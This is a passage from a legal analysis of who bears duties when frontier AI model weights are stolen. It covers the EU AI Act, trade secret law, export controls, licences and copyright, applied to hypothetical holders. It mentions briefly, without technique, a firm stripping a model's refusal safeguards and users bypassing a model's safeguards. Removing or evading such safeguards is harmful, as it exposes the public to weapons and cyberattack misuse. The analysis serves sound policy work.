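The new prohibition on intimate images and abuse material comes closest to a weight-based safety duty. It covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of certain systems by anyone. A system is covered if its purpose is to produce the material. It is also covered if it lacks reasonable safeguards and producing the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification. The Official Journal of the European Union lists refusal training and output filters among the possible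 safeguards. If A's model can produce such images and B has removed its refusals, B must add other protections or stay out of the EU market.

But this prohibition covers a narrow kind of harm. None of the duties in the table generally requires B to stop customers from using its service to design a weapon or attack a computer network. The rules on models with systemic risk cover those risks, but they bind B only if it is a model provider.

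The high-risk rules also require a firm that supplies a model for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's provider about the information and assistance the firm will give. A would be very unlikely to sign one with B. B would therefore probably be unable to comply, in which case it could not lawfully sell the system for high-risk uses once those rules apply.

### Private use, security agencies and leaks

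Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current exclusions, one of which exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". This exclusion covers C, and would do so even if C knew the weights were stolen. If C started using the model for paid work, C would become a deployer and would, for example, have to disclose any deepfakes C published for clients.

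C is not a provider either, because C has not developed a model or supplied one commercially. Giving copies to friends would not change this, because supplying a model counts as making it available only when it is part of a commercial activity. The same reasoning could apply to an activist who publishes stolen weights without a commercial purpose. A leak could therefore spread A's model to thousands of European computers without anyone becoming responsible for it as a provider.

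The Act also excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved. A state agency or private contractor that ran stolen weights only for such purposes would be outside the Act. If the contractor also sold the system to ordinary businesses, it would lose the exclusion for those sales.

The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market, so B can fine-tune A's model in private without yet owing any duties under the Act. The provision requires people to conduct these activities "in accordance with applicable Union law". The more natural reading is that other laws still apply to developers, but one could argue that B loses the exclusion because theft might breach EU rules on trade secrets. Even if B did lose it, few duties would apply before B supplied or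 used a system.

Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but a leaked model does not qualify. The European Commission describes a licence as a grant of permissions, and requires one that lets people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A has granted no such permissions, and a thief cannot grant them on A's behalf by including a licence file in the download. The exemption also never applies to a model with systemic risk. B charges for access, which would rule out the exemption even for a smaller model that A had released openly.

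### Orders and fines

The Commission's powers over B depend on whether B is a model provider. If it is, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and ask B to reduce the model's risks or recall it from the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. B's duties would begin when the model meets the test for systemic risk, even if B stays hidden and never notifies the Commission.

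If B provides only a system, a national market surveillance authority would normally supervise it. The Commission's AI Office does so instead when the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its model. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches by those who supply or use systems.

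Article 99(6) of the Act limits a small company's fines to the lower of the two figures. If B has an annual turnover of €10 million, it could be fined at most €700,000 for a prohibited practice and €300,000 for failing to mark its output. Article 101, which covers model providers, has no such rule for small companies. If B is a model provider, which is disputed, it could be fined up to €15 million under that article, fifty times the maximum for failing to mark output.

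Low revenue does not stop B from being a provider under the Act, unlike under the American size tests. EU countries can also set criminal penalties for breaches of the rules on AI systems, so a fine may not be the only risk.

Authorities could also try to stop B from using the weights at all. The Commission can recall a model from the market, but the guidelines do not mention making a provider delete its copy or return it to the original developer. The law on systems may go further. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, lets authorities order a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable, and the AI Office can use these powers for the systems it supervises, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. An authority could order B to shut down its European service on that basis. It is unclear whether the "product" also includes the weights stored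 on B's servers, which B could use to sell access elsewhere.

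## Theft, secrecy and export laws: duties not to take, keep or pass on weights

Because Firm B's copy of A's weights is unlawful, several older laws apply to B regardless of who trained the model or how small B is. They forbid taking the weights, using them, passing them on and, in some cases, keeping them or sending them abroad. But they are meant to protect A's business and the government's control over exports, and they contain almost nothing about how to hold a dangerous model safely.

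No court appears to have applied these laws to stolen frontier weights, so the conclusions about B and C come from the legal texts and from cases about other kinds of information.

### Weights as a trade secret

The main American statutes are the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime. Both define a trade secret as information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which member states put into their national laws, has nearly the same test.

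A's weights should qualify as a trade secret. A has never released them, and a rival would have to spend heavily to train an equivalent model. A's security only has to be reasonable, so the theft alone doesn't prove that it was inadequate. A developer that left its weights in an unprotected online folder would find it harder to show that its security was reasonable. The American statutes also require a link to a product or service that is in commerce or intended for it. A meets this requirement if it sells access to the model or plans to.

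Whether copyright protects weights as well is a separate dispute, which matters mainly for licence terms.

### What a buyer or downloader has to know

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person misappropriates a trade secret if they acquire it and know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft or bribery. Using or disclosing the secret is also misappropriation if the person knows or has reason to know, at that time, that it came through someone who used improper means to get it. The EU directive similarly covers anyone who knew or should have known that the secret came, directly or indirectly, from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

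B knew its copy was stolen, so it is liable under both laws from the day of purchase, however many middlemen there were.

Person C thought A had published the model. If that belief was reasonable, C did nothing wrong by downloading and running it. The belief might not be reasonable if the files came from an anonymous account while the break-in at A was widely reported. Once C learns the truth, perhaps from a letter from A's lawyers, any further use is misappropriation as long as the weights are still secret.

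The civil statute lists acquisition, disclosure and use, but not possession, so if C stops running the model and leaves the files on a hard drive, keeping them is arguably not misappropriation. A could still ask a court to prevent a threatened misuse.

B's customers are probably not liable for using the secret, because they send prompts and never receive the weights. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that Intel had not used stolen source code by running a program built from it, since Intel never had the source code. That case is harder for C to rely on, because C has the weights. C might still argue that nobody "knows" billions of numbers that no person can interpret.

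The criminal statute covers possession, but it requires more proof of what the holder knew and intended.

| Law | What it forbids | What the holder must know or intend | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (civil) | Acquiring, using or disclosing the secret | Knew or had reason to know of the improper means | Liable | Liable only for use or disclosure after C knew or should have known |
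| EU Trade Secrets Directive (civil) | Acquiring, using or disclosing the secret | Knew or should have known that the source was unlawful | Liable | Same as above |
| Economic Espionage Act, theft of trade secrets (criminal) | Stealing, copying, buying or possessing the secret, among other acts | Knew it was stolen, meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner | Probably guilty | Almost certainly not guilty |
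| Economic Espionage Act, economic espionage (criminal) | The same acts | Knew it was stolen, and intended or knew that a foreign government or its agent would benefit | Guilty only with a link to a foreign state | Not guilty |

A company that commits trade secret theft can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If A's training run cost $2 billion, as in the earlier example, B's maximum fine could be around $6 billion. California's SB 53, even if it covered B, would cap the penalty at $1 million per violation.

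B can't avoid these statutes just by operating from abroad. They apply to conduct abroad if somebody committed an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States, where B sells access. A federal appeals court applied this rule to a civil claim in *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024).

### A public leak may end the secret

Trade secret law stops protecting information once it is generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered DVD decryption code that people had copied across the internet. It overturned an order against a man who had posted the code, because the owner hadn't shown that it was still secret at the time. The court added that an obscure, brief or otherwise limited online posting does not necessarily destroy a secret.

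The outcome for C depends on when C downloads the weights and how far they have spread by then. If C finds them on a small forum within hours of the leak, they may still be secret, and a quick warning from A would bind C. If C gets them from a popular site a month later, after thousands of other people have downloaded them, they are probably no longer secret. Trade secret law would then not bind C, even if C knew about the theft.

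This is a poor fit for safety. The duty weakens as the number of copies outside anyone's control grows.

The leaker remains liable because publishing the weights was a wrongful disclosure. B also remains liable for what it did before the leak, and an American court could keep an order against B in place for a while to cancel the head start B gained. Under the EU directive, a court should lift its order once the information stops being secret, unless the defendant was responsible for the loss of secrecy.

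### The Linwei Ding prosecution

The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned computing infrastructure, not weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* During that period, an early-stage Chinese company was recruiting him as its chief technology officer. He founded his own company in China in 2023, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes one of that company's documents as proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

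In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The passage Mint quotes from the order concerns May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding was taking the files. Ding didn't apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme until later in 2023.

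The trade secret counts survived, and each carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The judge said the standard range of zero to six months was too low for such a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

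If B bought the weights for profit, theft of trade secrets would be the easier charge to prove, because it needs no link to a foreign government. But Ding was an employee who copied the files himself, whereas a case against B would depend on proving what B knew about its seller. Ding's sentence also suggests that a first offender can expect less than the maximum penalty, even for secrets this valuable.

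The government can act against buyers and brokers without a conviction. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). In February it had sanctioned a Russian broker that dealt in an American company's stolen secrets (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). The broker's position was similar to that of whoever sold the weights to B.

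### Computer crime and stolen property

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, mostly concerns the break-in. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) identifies the two provisions most relevant to attacks on AI systems. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands. An intruder who copies weights from A's servers breaches the first. Neither provision covers B and C, who never accessed A's computers, unless B helped to plan the intrusion.

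The position of a disloyal employee is less obvious. Federal appeals courts used to disagree about whether people exceed their authorised access by using it for a forbidden purpose. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would read the law narrowly, and it did so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). People now exceed authorised access if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not if they only misuse information they were entitled to obtain.

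An engineer who was allowed to copy A's weights and then sold them to B would therefore probably have broken trade secret law but not this provision. If A had limited who could read the weights, as RAND recommends for security, the same engineer would more likely have broken both.

The National Stolen Property Act probably doesn't cover B if the weights were copied over the internet. The Act makes it a crime to receive or possess stolen goods worth at least $5,000 that have crossed a state or national border, if the person knows they are stolen. But in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York held that source code a programmer had uploaded from Goldman Sachs was not "goods", because it was intangible. The Act might cover B if B had a stolen hard drive containing the weights, although the danger to the public would be the same in either case.

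### What a court can order a holder to do

If A finds B and sues, an American court can order B to stop using the weights. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also allows orders that require "affirmative actions" to protect the secret, which could include returning or deleting every copy. The EU directive explicitly lets courts order a defendant to destroy electronic files that contain the secret or hand them over to the owner. After a criminal conviction, an American court can order the defendant to forfeit the stolen material and can have it destroyed.

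In extraordinary circumstances, the American statute lets a court seize property without warning the holder. The holder must have misappropriated the secret by improper means or conspired to do so. B could argue that buying a copy afterwards doesn't meet this condition, and C doesn't meet it. The court must guard what it seizes, and until the hearing it must forbid anyone to connect a seized storage device to a network without both sides' consent. This is about as close as these laws come to requiring that weights be stored safely, and it applies only after the court has seized them.

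An order to delete the weights can reduce danger more than a safety duty can. If B obeys and has kept no hidden copies, B has nothing left to misuse, whereas a safety framework would leave B with a working model.

But a safety duty would bind B from the start, whereas an order comes only after someone has identified B and gone to court. A might also prefer not to sue, because a lawsuit would publicise the theft. Or A could settle by selling B a licence, which would end A's complaint without making the model any safer.

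Courts can also sometimes allow payment instead. The American statute allows a court, in exceptional circumstances, to let a defendant continue using a secret for a royalty. The EU directive allows compensation in place of an order against someone who didn't know and had no reason to know about the wrongdoing, if the order would cause them disproportionate harm and payment would reasonably satisfy the owner. If C had built a small business on the model before learning the truth, C could ask for this. The payment would compensate A but would not help anyone C's unguarded copy might harm.

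Deleting the weights can itself be illegal. If B wipes its servers to obstruct a federal investigation, it commits another crime. A safer course for a holder who wants to comply would be to stop running the model, isolate the copy and ask the court or the owner what to do with it. None of these statutes sets out such a procedure.

### How export law follows a copy

American export law reaches further. The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), generally cover American-made items wherever they are. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and passing it on within a foreign country is an "in-country transfer". Either can require a licence, whoever holds the item. A thief who sends A's weights from an American server to a foreign one has exported them, and if B resells them to a buyer in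 a third country, B has reexported them.

One rule in these regulations, General Prohibition Ten, comes close to a weight-based duty. Nobody may buy, sell, store, use or transfer an item they know was exported unlawfully. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that it was. B could break this rule by keeping the weights on its server. The rule also forbids disposing of the item, so B might need permission from BIS before deleting the weights.

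BIS has used this rule for AI hardware. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists May 2025 guidance on how it applies to advanced Chinese chips.

General Prohibition Ten applies only if the earlier transaction violated the export rules. If sending the weights to their destination required no licence, there was no export violation, even if the theft was obvious. The regulations also exclude software and technology that are available to the public without restriction. The exclusion doesn't clearly require the owner to have released the software or technology, so a wide leak might end export control as well as trade secret protection. BIS could reply that a thief cannot lift the owner's restrictions.

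### The 2025 control on closed weights

For a time, the United States controlled the export of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the export control list for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export weights to most places without applying for a licence.

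A's model would have been covered if it was more powerful than the best open-weight model. Sending it to China without a licence would then have been a violation, and General Prohibition Ten would have bound every later holder who knew of the violation. The rules would have created a strong duty, attached to the weights themselves, not to deal in them, but no duty to guard them or control how customers use the model.

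The government never enforced this control. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reports that the rule gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and, Akin Gump reports, told its officers not to enforce it. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, so the control stayed in the regulations for about eighteen months after the compliance date. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the repeal removed ECCN 4E091 and a related provision on weights produced abroad with American technology.

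The November rule covers chips, but it shows how a duty can pass to a later holder. It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving such a customer. The exporter must also warn the recipient about the restriction. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as obligations on companies that possess the hardware after export.

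If B were a Chinese company running A's model in a foreign data centre, this rule could limit the computing power available to it. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. B could probably run a smaller service on far fewer chips.

### The letter on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department has restricted particular models without a general rule about weights. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Anthropic responded by switching off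 both models for all customers.

The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Commerce withdrew the requirement. Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

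The Commerce letter's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users from specific countries, yet applied its restrictions to foreign nationals of every country. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic objection is that giving foreign nationals access to a model isn't an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but people who use Fable 5 send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights or source code. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation.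 According to Harvard Law Review, this would be unconvincing because the regulations don't treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputed that access is a release.

These objections would help B very little, because B received the weights themselves. The Harvard Law Review describes access to weights as "probably a technology release" and cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights the actual technology. On that view, an employee who gave controlled weights to a foreign national in San Francisco could be exporting them even if the files never left the city.

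The June letter had a different weakness against thieves. It was an "is informed" notice, which creates a licence requirement for the company BIS notifies. If B had bought stolen Fable 5 weights during those 18 days, the letter to Anthropic would probably not have bound B. BIS could send B a separate letter, but would have to find B first.

### Whether any weights are controlled now

As of early December 2026, no entry on the US export control list appears to name model weights. ECCN 4E091 is no longer on the list, and the Commerce Department has lifted the requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

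Some general restrictions still apply. A's unpublished weights are probably American technology under the regulations, so a person may need a licence to send them to an embargoed country, to many of the companies on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's trade blacklist), or to someone who will use them for weapons of mass destruction or for certain countries' military intelligence. General Prohibition Ten would bind B if B bought a copy knowing that it had reached its seller in breach of one of these rules.

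Otherwise, a thief could probably send A's weights to an ordinary company in most countries without breaking export law. The transfer would still be trade secret theft. But neither B nor the next buyer would take on an export duty by acquiring the copy.

### A model theft bill written mainly for distillation

The title of a bill before Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), suggests that it would fill this gap. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on 15 April 2026. The bill would direct the government to identify and publicly list foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. Officials would consider adding them to the Entity List, and the president could block their property in the United States and forbid transactions with them.

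As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* defines an attack as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to copy, build or improve another model. The definition lists conditions that "such querying" must meet, including using fraudulent credentials or breaking the terms of service. The word "querying" suggests that the bill is aimed at distillation. Huizenga equated model extraction with distillation, telling WIRX in *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* that "It's called model extraction, or distillation".

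The definition arguably also covers copied weights, because the bill's opening statement of purpose gives model weights as an example of the "capabilities" that attackers acquire. But copying files from a server isn't querying a model in any ordinary sense, and a thief who only runs the copy hasn't extracted anything to build another model. B has a weaker defence on the second point because it fine-tuned its copy, and a court might consider the result another model.

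A House committee later amended the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version as covering foreign entities that "illicitly access technical characteristics" of American models to replicate them or to develop, train or improve another model. This description fits the theft of weights much better, since weights are surely a technical characteristic. A buyer such as B might still argue that it was the thief who accessed them. If B is an American company, the bill does not cover it, because the sanctions apply only to foreign entities.

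Critics mostly worry that the bill is too broad. 何映辰 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮*, reports objections to making federal sanctions depend on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change often. The suggested fix is to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. That would protect ordinary researchers but exclude most thefts of weights, since someone who breaks into a server may never open a customer account.

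Even a version of the bill that clearly covered B would work by isolating it. Once the president had blocked transactions with B, American customers could no longer lawfully buy access from it. The bill as introduced wouldn't order B to delete the weights, secure them or restore the refusals B had removed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Neither chamber appears to have voted on it by early December, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

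## Licence conditions: whether they bind someone who never agreed

Model licences often contain the safety rules that theft and secrecy laws lack. They can ban dangerous uses, forbid removing safeguards and require warnings to users. But neither Firm B nor Person C has accepted a licence from Developer A.

Some legal rights bind people who never agreed to anything, and A might try to use one to enforce its licence conditions. The closest cases concern books, ships and software, so the conclusions about B and C apply older rules to a new kind of object.

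### What a model licence contains

A's contracts with its licensed operators are private, but Meta publishes the licences for its Llama models. Four parts of the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) are relevant here, and the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same structure.

- Meta gives permission to use, copy, modify and distribute the model under its "intellectual property or other rights".
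- Licensees must follow a separate policy on banned uses.
- Anyone who distributes the model must include a copy of the agreement.
- Meta may terminate the licence if the licensee breaches any term. The licensee must then delete the model and stop using it.

The second part contains most of the safety rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans using the model for weapons, malware and fraud, among many other things. Licensees also must not deliberately remove safety measures, and must tell end users about any known dangers of their AI systems.

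Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are standard licences that ban harmful uses. The Open RAIL-M licence from BigScience, a research collaboration, requires anyone who passes the model on to include the use restrictions in their own agreements as an "enforceable provision".

### Why contract law doesn't reach B or C

A contract binds only the people who are parties to it, a rule lawyers call privity. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to copied models. A developer's terms of service give it rights against users of its service, but may not help once somebody publishes a copy of the model.

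American companies often rely on *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court enforced a licence that came inside a box of software. Even that court said the licence would not bind someone who found a copy on the street. C's position is very similar to that person's. B behaved much worse than C but isn't a party to A's contracts either.

Meta tries to bind more people by stating that anyone who uses or distributes any part of Llama 4 agrees to the licence. This might bind someone who downloads Llama from an unofficial site that displays the terms, because Meta offers the model to the public on those terms. Henderson and Lemley write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that most American courts require only reasonable notice. But they add that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

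A never offered its model to the public. If the thief copied the weights from a licensed operator's server, A's licence might be in the same folder, and B might have read it. But A offered those terms to the operator, not to B. It would also be awkward for A to argue that B accepted the licence by using the model, because B would then have A's permission to use it.

Meta's policy raises a similar problem in Europe. It grants no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies based there. Someone domiciled in Lyon who downloads the published weights is therefore an unauthorised holder, even though the weights weren't stolen. Meta also claims in the policy that everyone who accesses or uses Llama 4 agrees to it. But California law, which governs the licence, generally requires each side of a contract to give something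 in exchange. Meta gives the person in Lyon no permission, so their supposed agreement to the policy may not be enforceable.

Requiring licensees to pass the terms on creates a chain of contracts, but the chain breaks when someone shares the weights without the terms, and a thief has no reason to include them. *Open RAIL M Unclear (2023)*, a critique of that licence's drafting, questions how far the licence was meant to express ethical concern and how far it was meant to pursue unethical users. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms.

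If B persuaded one of A's employees or licensees to break a promise of confidentiality, A might be able to sue B for inducing the breach. Any liability would be for helping to get the weights out, and B would still have no duty to follow the licence's safety rules.

### Copyright in weights

Copyright binds people even if they never agreed to anything. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source software licence could be conditions on the permission to copy. Anyone who copies the software without meeting those conditions infringes copyright.

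If A had copyright in its weights, B would have infringed it by copying them. C would have infringed it too, because an honest mistake can reduce the damages but isn't a defence. Copyright also survives a leak, unlike trade secret protection, so A could still tell C to stop.

Henderson and Lemley think American copyright law probably doesn't protect weights. Their first argument is that weights lack a human author. A's engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison could also fit training a model.

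Another argument against copyright in weights is that they are functional. American copyright doesn't cover processes, systems or methods of operation, and on this view weights are essentially instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary computer program, even though it is functional and practically unreadable. A person who copies all of it infringes copyright, and B likewise copied A's entire file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

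In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. This supports the first argument but doesn't settle it, because Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of an image, whereas A would name its staff. A could compare them to photographers, who own copyright in their pictures because they choose the subject, light and angle, even though a camera records the image.

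The main dispute is whether choosing data and training settings is creative in the same way. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi call this an open question in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024), which is mainly about EU law. A's best evidence would probably come from the later stages of training, when people write example answers and decide how the model should behave. But even then, the training process determines which numbers produce that behaviour. Protection for the weights as a whole therefore looks unlikely in the United States, though a court could reasonably disagree.

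A could also try to claim copyright through related material:

- The selection of training data might be original enough to protect, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting whatever is available online qualifies. They also doubt that the resulting model would count as a version of the dataset.
- The software that runs the model probably does have copyright. But B can usually run the weights with other software.

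Meta's takedown notices over the leaked LLaMA model relied on copyright. Meta eventually gave up, partly because recipients began to contest them.

### The EU's database right

The EU's 1996 Database Directive creates another right, which doesn't depend on creativity. People who invest substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. Franceschelli and colleagues think weights arguably qualify as a database, because they are a collection of numbers that a computer can retrieve individually.

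A would face at least three obstacles to claiming the EU's database right. First, in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating data doesn't count as investment in obtaining it, and A created the weights by training the model. Second, the contents of a database must be independent of one another, so each must have some value by itself, but a single weight has none without the others. Third, the right generally belongs only to makers based in the EU. If A is an American company, it probably has no database right in Europe even if weights qualify. A French developer such as Mistral would avoid this third obstacle.

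### Other people's works inside the weights

A different copyright owner, one whose work was in the training data, might have a claim against B. Franceschelli and colleagues describe training as a form of compression, so that weights may contain a copy of some of the training data or a work derived from it. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorized.

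Neither case decided whether a developer owns copyright in its weights. But under the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter might be able to sue B for copying weights onto a German server, even if A had no copyright in them.

### What copyright would leave out

Even if A has copyright in the weights, B would have no duty to use the model safely. A licence condition limits the permission that a licensee receives, and B has no permission. B infringes by copying the weights, whether or not it then keeps the safeguards.

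Copyright owners may not be able to use copyright to enforce safety rules against licensees either. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. The ban on bots in the game *World of Warcraft* had no such connection, so players who used them only breached their contract. A court would probably treat a ban on using a model to design weapons the same way.

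### Restrictions that run with the thing

When neighbours agree that nobody will build a factory on a piece of land, the agreement can sometimes bind later owners who never signed it. Lawyers call such a restriction a servitude. If A's safety terms attached to the weights in the same way, they would bind B even though B never agreed to them.

English judges once seemed open to enforcing limits on the use of movable goods (chattels) against people who had never agreed to them. In *De Mattos v. Gibson* (1858), a judge said that someone who acquires property knowing of an earlier contract about its use should not use it in breach of that contract. In 1926 the Privy Council, then the highest court for much of the British Empire, applied this principle to the buyer of a ship. Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, examined the idea in his 1928 article "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels". But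 in *Port Line v. Ben Line* (1958), an English judge declined to follow the 1926 decision.

American courts have also mostly refused to enforce such restrictions. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus* (1908), a publisher had printed a notice in a novel forbidding anyone to resell it for less than a dollar. The Supreme Court held that copyright law did not let the publisher enforce the notice against a shop that knew about it but had no contract with the publisher.

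Molly Shaffer Van Houweling's article "The New Servitudes" (2008) discusses why the law disfavours these restrictions. Goods change hands often and rarely have a public register, so a buyer may have trouble finding out what the restrictions are. A restriction can also outlast its purpose or harm people who had no say in it, for example by reducing competition.

Safety terms avoid some of these problems. B knows the weights are stolen, so it can hardly claim to be surprised by them. A ban on designing weapons also protects outsiders and doesn't stop anyone from competing with A. But C believes the release was genuine and may never have seen A's terms, so even the principle in *De Mattos* would not bind C.

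But a servitude has to attach to property, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers have any in their weights. A servitude would also make B's safety duties depend on which server the thief broke into, which makes no sense as a safety rule. If the thief took the weights from a licensed operator, A had supplied that copy subject to restrictions, but A had never supplied the copy on its own server to anyone.

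Federal copyright law might also block the claim. It overrides, or preempts, state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, and Henderson and Lemley explain that it can do so even when copyright doesn't protect the material. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected a social media company's attempt to use its terms to control public data that it didn't own. Henderson and Lemley think narrow safety terms are more likely to survive preemption than bans on competition, because they concern harmful use more than copying.

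That argument is stronger for contracts than for servitudes. The court in *ProCD* enforced the software licence partly because a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. A restriction that bound every later holder of the weights would look much more like copyright.

Courts would also have to decide which of a developer's terms concern safety. Meta's policy bans spam, military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure as well as illegal weapons. A private company wrote these bans, and some might stop useful work. Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to ban harmful uses directly, which would also bind B wherever its copy came from. For B, that seems better than extending servitudes to weights.

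### B's duties compared with a paying customer's

Suppose A licenses its model to a hospital company on terms like Meta's. The table compares the hospital company's licence duties with those of B and C.

| Licence term | Hospital company | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't use the model for weapons or malware | Bound by the licence and by criminal law | Bound only by criminal law | Bound only by criminal law |
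| Don't remove safety measures | Bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| Tell end users about known dangers | Bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| Pass the terms on with any copy | Bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| Delete the model when the licence ends | Bound | Not bound by the licence, but a court can order deletion | Not bound by the licence, but a court may be able to order deletion |

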